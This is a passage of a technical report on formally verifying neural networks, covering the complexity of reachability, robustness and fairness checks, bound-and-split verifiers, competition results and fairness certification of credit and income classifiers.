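The inputs of a classifier can take infinitely many values, but the automaton reads these values as words and itself has only finitely many states. A second copy of the network adds more words to read side by side, which a finite automaton can handle. Nothing here corresponds to the two unbounded stacks that the proof for pushdown programs needed.

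### "For every input there is another"

The proof allows quantifiers in any order, so linear real arithmetic can also express, for example, that every declined applicant could get approved by raising their income by at most 1. This is false for the credit classifier, since an applicant with a = 1 and g = 0 would need an income of 3. Another example is surjectivity, which means that every output has an input that produces it. Bollig writes this as ∀y ∃x. N(x) = y.

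Switching between "for all" and "there is" raises the computational complexity much less here than in HyperLTL. Wurm's 2026 paper applies a 1985 theorem by Sontag, which places statements of linear real arithmetic in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with NP and coNP. The number of alternating blocks of quantifiers determines the level. Statements with only "there is" are in NP, those with only "for all" are in coNP, and those with "for all" followed by "there is" are in Π₂ᴾ, one level higher. The translated network adds no alternations, because the input determines every value inside the network, so either quantifier can introduce these values. Problems at every level of the hierarchy can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

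The quantifiers in a property give an upper bound on how hard it is to decide, and some properties are easier than that bound. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use a simpler test of surjectivity for networks with one output. They set all the network's added constants to zero. The original network is surjective exactly when the modified network has a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. This test needs only "there is", so the problem is in NP.

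Other properties do need the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An attacker who tampers with the training data may plant a backdoor, which makes the network misclassify any input that contains a small pattern called a trigger. To decide whether a network has a trigger, one must decide whether there is a pattern that works for all inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class for "there is" followed by "for all", if the pattern consists of values from a finite list. A polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier therefore cannot settle it unless the hierarchy collapses.

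### The credit example in full

One can find all fairness violations in the credit example by going through the cases in the formula. Each case corresponds to an activation pattern, which specifies whether each ReLU's output is zero or positive. The two copies have one ReLU each, so there are four patterns. The first copy has g = 0 and the weighted sum a − 2, and the second has g = 1 and the weighted sum a − 1.

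| Neuron for g = 0 | Neuron for g = 1 | Incomes with this pattern | Score for g = 0 | Score for g = 1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | −1 | −1 | none |
| zero | positive | 1 < a ≤ 2 | −1 | a − 2 | a = 2 |
| positive | zero | none | – | – | none |
| positive | positive | 2 < a ≤ 4 | a − 3 | a − 2 | 2 < a < 3 |

In the first row, the classifier declines both applicants. In the second, it declines the applicant with g = 0 and approves the other if a − 2 ≥ 0, which in this row holds only at a = 2. The third pattern is impossible because it requires both a > 2 and a ≤ 1. In the last row, the decisions differ if a − 3 < 0 and a − 2 ≥ 0. The classifier is therefore unfair at every income with 2 ≤ a < 3, always against the applicant with g = 0. Swapping the values of g between the copies gives the same pairs in reverse order.

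An applicant with income a = 2.5 and g = 0 has a score of −0.5, so the classifier declines the application. If the income changes by at most 0.4, it stays between 2.1 and 2.9 and the score is at most −0.1, so the decision is robust to changes of this size. It is not robust to changes of 0.5, since an income of 3 gives a score of 0, which is enough for approval. An applicant with the same income of 2.5 but g = 1 has a score of 0.5 and gets the credit, so the first applicant's rejection is unfair despite being robust to income changes of 0.4.

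### What deciding costs

Within one activation pattern, every neuron computes a linear function, so looking for a violation means solving a system of linear inequalities. Linear programming does this in polynomial time, even if some inequalities are strict. The difficulty is the number of patterns, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons.

Reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired gaps in it. A proof that a problem is in NP needs a short certificate for every "yes" instance. The 2017 proof used an input that produces the forbidden output as the certificate, but didn't show that such an input can always be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. Linear programming then finds an input of polynomially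 bounded length. They also conclude that reachability can be decided in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

The other half of the proof shows that reachability is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Its instances are lists of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes all of them true. One of Sälzer and Lange's constructions uses an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of v variables and the network

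N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − cⱼ(x))

where cⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, with xᵢ for Xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ for "not Xᵢ". The first sum is at most v/2, and it equals v/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is zero for such inputs only if every clause contains a true term. The output v/2 is therefore reachable exactly if some assignment makes all the clauses true. The 2017 construction had a different way of forcing the inputs towards 0 and 1, which failed because it also let through values in between.

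Since an absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, this network has one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

Robustness and fairness must hold for all inputs, so they belong to coNP, which contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. A certificate of unfairness is an activation pattern for the two copies in which linear programming finds a violating pair. Wurm's 2024 paper classifies several versions of robustness:

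- With the largest difference in any attribute as the distance, local robustness is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whether it concerns the class or the scores. Global robustness of the scores is coNP-complete too.
- For networks without any non-linear function, the local versions take polynomial time with this distance or the Manhattan distance.
- With the Euclidean distance, local robustness remains coNP-hard for ReLU networks, but the proof that it belongs to coNP no longer works because the constraints are not linear.

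So global robustness is in the same complexity class as local robustness, even though it involves a second unknown input. Wurm's hardness proof for the global version also reduces from 3SAT, using a network that outputs 0 when all inputs are ½. The output can reach m if some assignment satisfies all m clauses, and is at most m − 1 otherwise. Two outputs can therefore differ by more than m − ½ if and only if the clauses are satisfiable.

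A two-run property can even be easier to check than a one-run property. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies injectivity, which requires that no two different inputs produce the same output. For networks with one hidden layer, n neurons and d inputs, the number of steps needed to check it is about (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in n, so the number of inputs affects only the first factor. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the running time can't be split this way for the one-run question of whether such a network ever has a positive output.

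When a network has few inputs, the number of patterns that occur is often far below 2ⁿ. The third pattern in the credit example, for instance, does not occur for any input. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists only the patterns that occur on a region of inputs. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most w neurons each has on the order of w^(hd) such patterns, which is polynomial in w if h and d are fixed.

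For example, 50 neurons in one hidden layer with three inputs divide the input space into at most 20,876 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (more than 10¹⁵) conceivable on/off patterns of the neurons. For fairness with a yes-or-no sensitive attribute and three other inputs, the two copies of the network share those three inputs, so their 100 neurons give at most 166,751 regions. For global robustness with three inputs, the copies have separate inputs, so their regions can form up to 20,876² combinations, or about 436 million. Froese and colleagues show that the exponent cannot be substantially reduced if 3SAT takes exponential time, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis states.

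Verification can still be hard with few inputs if the network can be arbitrarily deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains coNP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Decidability itself depends on the number of layers being fixed. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks of the same width that repeatedly receive their own output as input. With no limit on the number of repetitions, even approximating the worst-case output is undecidable.

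In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examines whether the hard instances depend on carefully chosen weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and constant of a network with one hidden layer. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. The proof uses 3SAT instances in which either all clauses can be satisfied together or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. This creates a large gap between the possible outputs, and for m clauses the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). The theorem concerns the worst-case network before noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

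### From reachability to fairness

The product network turns fairness into a reachability problem. A simple reduction in the opposite direction shows that fairness is at least as hard as reachability. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let N be a network with one output, and suppose the question is whether N(x) ≥ 0 for some allowed input x. Add a sensitive attribute g, which is 0 or 1, and build a classifier that assigns (x, g) to the positive class exactly when

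min(N(x), g − ½) ≥ 0

If g = 0, the minimum is at most −½, so the class is always negative. If g = 1, the second term is ½, so the class is positive exactly when N(x) ≥ 0. Therefore, two applicants who differ only in g receive different classes exactly when N(x) ≥ 0, so the classifier is fair with respect to g exactly when N(x) is negative for every allowed x.

For example, let N(x) = x − 3. If x ranges from 0 to 4, the classifier is unfair, because at x = 3.5 it accepts the applicant with g = 1 and rejects the one with g = 0. If x is at most 2, the classifier rejects everyone and is fair. For any N, however complicated, certifying fairness means proving that N never reaches 0 on the allowed inputs.

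A ReLU network can compute this minimum, because min(u, v) = v − ReLU(v − u). The network also has to carry g through the earlier layers, which takes one extra neuron per layer, since ReLU(g) = g when g is 0 or 1. In the 3SAT construction above, subtracting v/2 from the output turns "reaches v/2" into "reaches 0", so individual fairness is coNP-hard for ReLU networks. With the upper bound from linear real arithmetic, it is coNP-complete. Wurm's 2026 paper proves that counterfactual fairness is also coNP-complete.

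The reduction works for any class of models that can add the input g and build this minimum, not only for ReLU networks. If reachability is undecidable for such a class, individual fairness is undecidable too. If the class can also run two copies of a model side by side and compare their decisions, an algorithm for either problem yields one for the other.

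## Robustness verifiers for image and control networks

An exact method for ReLU networks can check every activation pattern separately, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and image classifiers have thousands of neurons. Practical verifiers therefore try to prove a property for many patterns at once. For each neuron, they compute a range that is certain to contain its value, and they split the problem into cases only if these ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds.

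### Bounds, relaxations and splits

Suppose a verifier has to prove that an image keeps its class when its brightness changes by x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The margin is the score of the image's class minus the highest other score. In this example, a network with two hidden neurons computes the margin as

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

The image keeps its class as long as the margin m(x) is positive. The property is true because the margin is 0.1 up to x = 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.1 at x = 1.

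The method that requires the least computation bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so m(x) is at least 0.1 + 0 − 2 · 0.5 = −0.9. This bound is sound but too loose to prove robustness, because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires x ≤ 0, with the second's highest value, which requires x = 1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If a ReLU has an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

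αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the origin. If the range of z does not include both signs, the ReLU is already linear and needs no relaxation. Verifiers call such a neuron stable and all others unstable.

In the example, the second neuron's output is at most 0.25(x + 1) and the first neuron's is at least αx. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the margin is at least −0.4. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −0.9 again, so choosing the slopes well gives a tighter bound.

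Since −0.4 is still negative, the verifier splits the problem at the first neuron. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.1. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x. The second neuron's input then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5x, and the margin is at least 0.1 + x − x = 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the property.

This method is known as branch and bound. Whenever a bound fails to prove that the class stays the same, the verifier runs the network on the input that the bound suggests is worst. If the class changes, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits another unstable neuron and bounds the two new cases. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and linear programming gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. It can take up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons, but it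 is fast when a few well-chosen splits are enough.

### What current tools attempt

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest comparison of these tools, held in July 2026. The competition used 553 networks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing would lower a tool's expected score.

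The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors, improves their slopes by gradient ascent and combines them with branch and bound. The second-place tool, vibecheck, combines much the same techniques. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks with only about 70,000 parameters, with the number of layers and attention heads reduced to make verification manageable. It also excludes images that a basic linear-bound method could already verify.

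Most work on robustness concerns local robustness, which covers the neighbourhood of a fixed input. Global robustness involves two unknown inputs and is much harder to verify. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early verifier, could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

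Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness for two reasons. It requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also covers a much larger set of inputs, so fewer neurons are stable and the verifier has to split more often. One proposal is to concentrate on local robustness for now, but with a bound on how much the scores may change.

### Why nearby inputs cannot all share a class

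The obvious definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to have the same class. Only a constant classifier can satisfy this if steps of at most ε connect all the inputs.

For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1, let the distance between two images be the largest change in any pixel, and let ε be 0.1. A picture of a stop sign can fade into a picture of a speed limit sign in ten equal steps. No step changes any pixel by more than 0.1, so each image must have the same class as the one before it, and the two signs must therefore have the same class. The same argument applies to any other two images and, with more steps, to a smaller ε. Most of the intermediate images are meaningless blends, but the requirement covers them too.

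The argument fails if the inputs fall into groups that are more than ε apart, as they do when an attribute can only be 0 or 1. It also fails for the strict version of individual fairness, which compares only applicants with identical incomes. But it applies if fairness allows a tolerance, as in a definition discussed by Athavale and colleagues that compares applicants of different genders whose other attributes differ by at most ε. An applicant with g = 0 must then have the same class as one with g = 1 and a slightly higher income, who must have the same class as one with g = 0 and a still higher income. Repeating this step reaches every income, so the classifier must again be constant.

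### Three weaker requirements

Katz and colleagues proposed one solution in 2017, the definition of global robustness from the opening section. It limits the change in each score to δ instead of fixing the class. Small changes can then add up over a series of steps, but not without limit. In the fading example, ten steps can change a score by at most 10δ, so a network whose score for "stop sign" varies by 10 across all images needs a δ of at least 1.

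Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that a bound on how much the scores change does not show whether the class changes, which is what matters for a classifier. However, if no score moves by more than δ, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2δ, so any input whose top score leads by more than 2δ keeps its class.

Another solution is the extra "not robust" class from the previous section, which lets a pair of nearby inputs pass if either receives it. Any two ordinary classes must then be separated by a strip of "not robust" inputs too wide for any permitted change to cross. According to Boetius and Leue, this definition may suit applications where failure on inputs that consist only of noise is acceptable. A network could satisfy it by labelling everything "not robust", so the certificate is of little use unless most realistic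 inputs receive ordinary classes.

The remaining solution applies the requirement only to confident decisions. If the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold κ, it must assign every similar input to the same class. Inputs near the boundary between two classes cause no violation as long as the network's confidence there does not exceed κ. This solution has a similar weakness, since a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the property without being robust in any useful sense.

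### Writing the property as a network

All three versions involve two unknown inputs, but an ordinary verifier takes one input from a box (a range for each variable) and checks a simple condition on the output. Boetius and Leue convert the problem to this form with the two hand-built networks mentioned earlier, an input network before the copies of the classifier and a satisfaction network after them. The construction for the bound on scores works as follows.

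1. The free variables are an input x and a change τ, with every component of τ between −ε and ε. Together they form a box.
2. The input network turns them into the pair x and x + τ. If a component of x + τ leaves the permitted range, the network moves it back to the nearest permitted value. With x = 0.95 and τ = 0.1, for example, the second value is 1 instead of 1.05.
3. Two copies of the classifier compute the scores of the two inputs.
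4. The satisfaction network computes δ minus the largest difference between matching scores. Its output is non-negative exactly when the pair satisfies the property.

The verifier then only has to prove that the combined network's output is never negative. Moving a value back into its range takes minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can compute, so the combined network contains no new kind of operation.

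More complicated conditions work the same way. In the version with a "not robust" class, the satisfaction network replaces each "or" with a maximum and each "and" with a minimum. For fairness with respect to a sensitive attribute with A values, the input network turns one applicant into A versions, one for each value. Boetius and Leue also express monotonicity, which requires that raising one input never raises, or never lowers, a certain output.

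Until recently, the competition's standard format for properties could not directly express conditions that apply one network to several inputs, so designers had to do this by building the conditions into the network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, supports such conditions, and the competition included new benchmarks written only in that version.

### Keeping the two copies linked

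A combined network makes the property checkable in principle, but a verifier that bounds each copy separately can lose most of the information about how the two inputs are related. In the brightness example, m(x) lies between 0.1 and 0.6. If two brightness changes x and x′ differ by at most 0.1, a verifier that uses only the range of each copy's output must still allow for the outputs to differ by 0.5. The true maximum difference is 0.1, because the slope of m is always between −1 and 1. Better bounds on the individual copies cannot help, since these are already exact.

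The solution is to give the difference between matching neurons a variable of its own. Fukuda and colleagues call these variables relational neurons. A method known as interleaving twin-network encoding introduced the bounds for them that a later tool, RaVeN, also uses. If Δz is the difference between the inputs of two matching ReLUs and Δy the difference between their outputs, the calculation goes layer by layer:

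- Where a layer computes weighted sums, the same weights apply to the differences. The added constants are the same in both copies and cancel out.
- At a ReLU, Δy always lies between 0 and Δz. If both inputs are negative, Δy is 0, and if both are positive, Δy equals Δz.
- If Δz may have either sign and lies between l and u, two straight lines bound Δy: l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

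In the example, each ReLU's input difference is between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding their output differences separately limits the difference in m to 0.1 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.3. The two straight lines reduce this bound to 0.2, which is twice the true value but much better than 0.5.

### SABRE

RaVeN computes such bounds once and cannot verify the property if they are too wide. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, adds branch and bound. It splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first copy of the network or in the second, rather than on whether an individual neuron's input is negative or positive. To choose where to split, SABRE uses the dual of a linear program to estimate how much each split would tighten the bound on the output. In a small network in the paper, splitting an individual neuron narrowed the range of the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, whereas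 splitting the matching difference narrowed it to between −0.067 and 0.15.

The experiments covered 817 problems on five networks. One network is from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Two MNIST networks classify handwritten digits, one with fully connected layers (F) and one with convolutional layers (C). The CIFAR network classifies small colour photographs, and the GTSRB network classifies traffic signs. All the branch-and-bound methods ran only on the problems that RaVeN had failed to solve. ClasIS and DualIS both split individual neurons, but only DualIS considers the differences when choosing which neurons to split. RandRS splits differences chosen at random.

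| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by ClasIS | Added by DualIS | Added by RandRS | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST-F | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST-C | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | – | 817 | 115 | 93 | 98 | 116 | 204 |

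SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems (39%) within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Random splits of differences solved more problems in total than well-chosen splits of individual neurons, which suggests that what a verifier splits matters as much as where it splits.

CIFAR is the exception. At a permitted input difference of 1/256, SABRE added 5 solved problems, while each neuron-splitting method added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the neuron-splitting methods added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the reversal to the CIFAR network's many unstable neurons and to the small gain from splitting a difference that is already small.

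Fukuda and colleagues also state that SABRE "remains approximative and is therefore incomplete". The brightness example shows why. Suppose SABRE's kind of split has already established that x is larger than x′. Both differences at the ReLUs are then between 0 and 0.1, which still allows m to fall by 0.2. Both neurons receive the same difference as input, so there is no other difference to split. The bounds don't take into account where x lies, which matters because the first neuron passes on the difference only if its inputs are positive. Splitting the individual neurons in both copies would add this information and prove the true bound of 0.1. They leave combining the two kinds of split to future work.

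"Global" covers a different range of inputs for each kind of network. For ACAS Xu, the two inputs may come from anywhere in the operating range. For the image networks, both must come from a small box around one chosen image, in which no pixel differs from that image by more than a set bound, between 2/256 and 12/256. Verifying the image properties still requires two copies of the network because they concern pairs of inputs, but each certificate covers only the surroundings of a single image.

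### Verifying confident decisions

Two tools from 2024 cover the whole input space by checking the property only for confident decisions. They measure confidence differently, which affects what they can verify and how exact their results are.

Athavale and colleagues use the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. Classifiers usually compute class probabilities from the scores z₁, …, zₙ with the softmax function, which divides e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all n classes. Marabou, the verifier they build on, supports only piecewise linear functions, so they replace softmax in two steps.

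They first rewrite it with the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as Sig(zᵢ − L), where L is the logarithm of the sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes. If M is the highest of the other scores, L lies between M and M + log(n − 1). Therefore,

Sig(zᵢ − M − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − M)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this puts the probability of the first class between 0.576 and 0.731; the true value is 0.665. The second step replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight pieces that differ from it by at most η, set to 0.005.

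The tool uses the lower bound as its approximation of the confidence. Athavale and colleagues prove that the approximation is too low by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2η

The first term is zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To certify decisions above a confidence κ, the tool has to prove the property for all inputs whose approximated confidence exceeds κ minus this error. With ten classes and κ = 0.9, that threshold would be 0.4, but the soundness theorem covers only approximated confidences above 0.5. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs. Their own networks had at most 50 neurons.

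One of these networks has three outputs and uses data from COMPAS, a system that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Athavale and colleagues report that the network is fair for confidences above 0.999 when ethnicity is the sensitive attribute. Their verifier also found a pair of inputs that violates fairness with a true confidence of 0.969, and the range between the two values remains undecided. The fairness proof took almost three hours, while finding a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 took 26 seconds.

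VHAGaR, the tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, avoids softmax by defining confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next. It looks for the lowest threshold above which no permitted change can alter the class, rather than checking a given threshold. To do this, it writes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and searches for the most confident input whose class a permitted change can alter. In the program, a variable with the value 0 or 1 represents whether a ReLU is off or on.

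The solver continually improves a lower and an upper bound on this threshold, so its result is useful even if time runs out. VHAGaR speeds up the solver with two additions. First, it derives relations between matching neurons from the type of change. For example, if the change blackens part of an image, no pixel can become brighter, and this may determine which copy has the larger value at later neurons. Second, it uses gradient methods to search for inputs that the network classifies confidently but whose class the change can still alter, which gives the solver a good lower bound from the start. On two MNIST networks, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the same program without these additions.

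Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, with a limit of three hours per problem. For an MNIST network with 550 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, VHAGaR placed the threshold between 23% and 44% of the highest confidence the network can reach on any input. Marabou, which they extended to search for the threshold, placed it between 3% and 181%, and an upper bound above 100% certifies nothing because the network cannot exceed its highest confidence.

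### What a proved bound is worth

A certificate for the whole input space covers every image that meets the confidence threshold, but realistic images may not meet it. For the same MNIST network and pixel changes of up to 0.1, VHAGaR placed the threshold between 49% and 59%, while the most confident images in the dataset reached only about 30% on average across the classes. The certificate is therefore correct but does not cover typical images. More computing time would not change this, because even the lower bound is well above 30%.

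The threshold is so high partly because the property has to hold for every possible combination of pixels, including meaningless noise. If the network classifies some noise with high confidence and a small change alters the class, the threshold must exceed that confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that one could in theory restrict the property to meaningful images, but that this would require a formal definition of such images, which generally does not exist. A high threshold therefore leaves real digits outside the proof, but it does not show that the network is fragile on them.

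For other networks and changes, the certificates apply to realistic images. If the change blackens a five-by-five-pixel square in the corner, the threshold for the same network is 9%. A smaller network, trained to resist attacks, has a threshold of at most 58% for pixel changes of up to 0.05, and its confidence on images in its dataset reaches 73%.

The results of Athavale and colleagues have a similar but more extreme problem. They write that their German credit network is robust at all input distances if the confidence is at least 0.75. Taken literally, this means that any applicant with that confidence has the same class as every other applicant. But the network uses both classes, since the verifier found counterexamples at lower thresholds. So the statement can be true only if no applicant reaches a confidence of 0.75, and then the certificate covers nobody. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge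 that networks with low confidence can satisfy their property trivially, and regard such networks as undesirable for other reasons.

A certificate is also limited to the type of change it describes. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel hardly changes it for a human reader, but pixels along the edges of the strokes turn from black to white. Under the distance used above, this is the largest change possible, so a proof for changes of up to 0.1 does not apply. VHAGaR can verify such shifts separately. For the MNIST network with 550 neurons, the threshold is 93% for shifts of one to three pixels in each direction and about 80% for rotations by 10 degrees.

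Robustness does not imply accuracy. A network that confidently classifies every 7 as a 1 may pass all of these checks, because they only compare the network's answers with each other. But if someone has checked that the network classifies the fixed input correctly, a local robustness certificate extends that correct answer to all the inputs around it.

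## Individual fairness of income and credit classifiers

Classifiers that predict income or credit risk are much smaller than image classifiers. They take 6 to 20 facts about a person as input, and most of the networks that researchers have verified have 300 neurons or fewer. Nearly all of this work uses the same four data sets. Researchers use them to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult Census), whether a borrower is a good risk (German Credit), whether a client will open a term deposit (Bank Marketing), and whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS). The sensitive attribute is usually gender, race or age.

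With networks this small, exact methods are often affordable. The harder parts are covering every possible applicant and deciding which applicants count as similar.

### Definitions of similar treatment

The simplest definition, given in the opening section, requires the class to stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. Biswas and Rajan call this property individual fairness, and Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) call it counterfactual fairness in *NNV3*. Khedr and Shoukry call a violation of it individual discrimination. Checking the property for one applicant takes two runs of the network if the attribute has two values. A verifier is needed only if the property has to hold for the whole input space.

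A looser definition of similarity also lets the other attributes differ slightly, by at most δᵢ for attribute i. Khedr and Shoukry check this version over the whole input space. NNV3 checks it around given applicants, with the same radius ε for all numerical attributes.

Another definition bounds the difference between the outputs instead of requiring the same class:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε → |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

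*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi et al., 2022) verifies individual fairness over the whole input space, using a distance d learned from data. One option is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − x′)ᵀS(x − x′)), where the matrix S determines how much a difference in each direction counts. For example, if S weights squared differences in income by 1 and squared differences in a neighbourhood score by 0.01, a ten-point difference in the score counts as much as a one-unit difference in income.

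As with global robustness, bounding the difference between outputs does not guarantee that two similar applicants get the same decision. With an approval threshold of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, outputs of 0.46 and 0.54 satisfy the definition, even though one applicant is approved and the other is rejected.

The learned distance partly addresses discrimination through proxies. Khedr and Shoukry point out that removing the sensitive attribute from the data does not remove discrimination, because other attributes may predict the sensitive one. Definitions that change only the sensitive attribute have the same limitation. A bank's network could ignore race, decline everyone from certain postcodes and still pass the check. If the distance gives postcodes little weight, applicants from different postcodes count as similar, and the verifier can find the violation. Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual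 fairness in 2017 as a causal definition that also covers proxies, because a change in the sensitive attribute also changes whatever that attribute causes. The version in NNV3 keeps all other attributes fixed.

Whichever definition a tool uses, someone has to choose its numbers, and that is a moral choice. In one experiment, Khedr and Shoukry scale all attributes to run from 0 to 1 and use the same tolerance for each. In Adult Census, ages run from 17 to 90 and capital gains up to $99,999, so a tolerance of 0.05 treats an age gap of three and a half years and a capital gains gap of nearly $5,000 as equally negligible. Another option is to set a separate tolerance for each attribute. For example, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) allows working hours to differ by one hour a week. The distance can also be learned from data, but then whoever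 selects the data and the learning method makes the moral choice.

### Checking every possible applicant

Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair, the product-network tool from the opening section, runs separately on each combination of categorical attributes, such as occupation and marital status. It reports the share of combinations in which it finds no violation. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for German Credit.

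After ordinary training on Adult Census, 1.77% of the combinations passed when only the sensitive attribute could change. Khedr and Shoukry then added a penalty based on an upper bound on the difference between the two copies' outputs to the training objective. This raised the share to 97.86% and lowered accuracy from 84.55% to 82.33%. On German Credit, the share rose from 14.81% to 92.59% and accuracy fell from 75.30% to 72.66%.

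Khedr and Shoukry's penalty is a crude measure of individual fairness. To make it easy to compute, they bound the difference in output over all pairs of applicants, not just similar ones, so the penalty can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output. With a heavy penalty and a tolerance on the numerical attributes, all combinations in German Credit passed, but accuracy fell to 66.33%.

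Khedr and Shoukry also report 100% for Adult Census with such a tolerance, at 82.34% accuracy. By the step-by-step argument from the previous section, if the numerical attributes can take any value in their ranges, the network must put all applicants who share categorical attributes in the same class, so age and working hours cannot affect the decision. Khedr and Shoukry guard against trivial networks by checking that the share of positive decisions stays similar, and it does, at 17.4% compared with 20.8% before. But this check cannot detect a network that gives the same decision to everyone with the same combination of categorical attributes.

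Results from the same tool show that a local check can reveal little about the whole input space. With a tolerance of 0.03, the tool found no violations around the training examples, but only 65.98% of the combinations passed the global check. The remaining violations were far from the training data.

Biswas and Rajan's Fairify uses Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, instead of a neural network verifier. For Adult Census, it splits the input space into 16,000 parts. Within a small part, many neurons always output zero, so Fairify can delete them without changing any decision. In the worked credit example, the only ReLU outputs zero for both values of g whenever the income is at most 1. Z3 then searches the smaller network for an unfair pair.

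Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks from four sources. *Correct-By-Construction* reports that Fairify found 19 of them unfair, proved none fair and could not decide the other 6. It also reports that, for a network with 124 neurons trained on Adult Census, Fairify took almost three hours to process 21 of the 16,000 parts. It found violations in 15 of them and could not decide the other 6.

### From a verdict to a percentage

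*FairQuant* replaced the solver with interval analysis, which is faster because it computes ranges instead of solving formulas exactly. For each part of the input space, the tool computes one output range for the applicants with one value of the sensitive attribute and another for their counterparts. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the classifier treats all pairs in that part alike, and if they lie on opposite sides, it treats all pairs differently. Otherwise, the tool halves the part along the attribute that seems to influence the output most and repeats the analysis on each half.

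The paper illustrates this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score a from 1 to 5, a gender g (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience b from 0 to 5. It hires an applicant if

0.2 · ReLU(2a + 1.2b + 0.5g) − ReLU(−0.2a + 0.4b + 0.7g) > 0

There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender.

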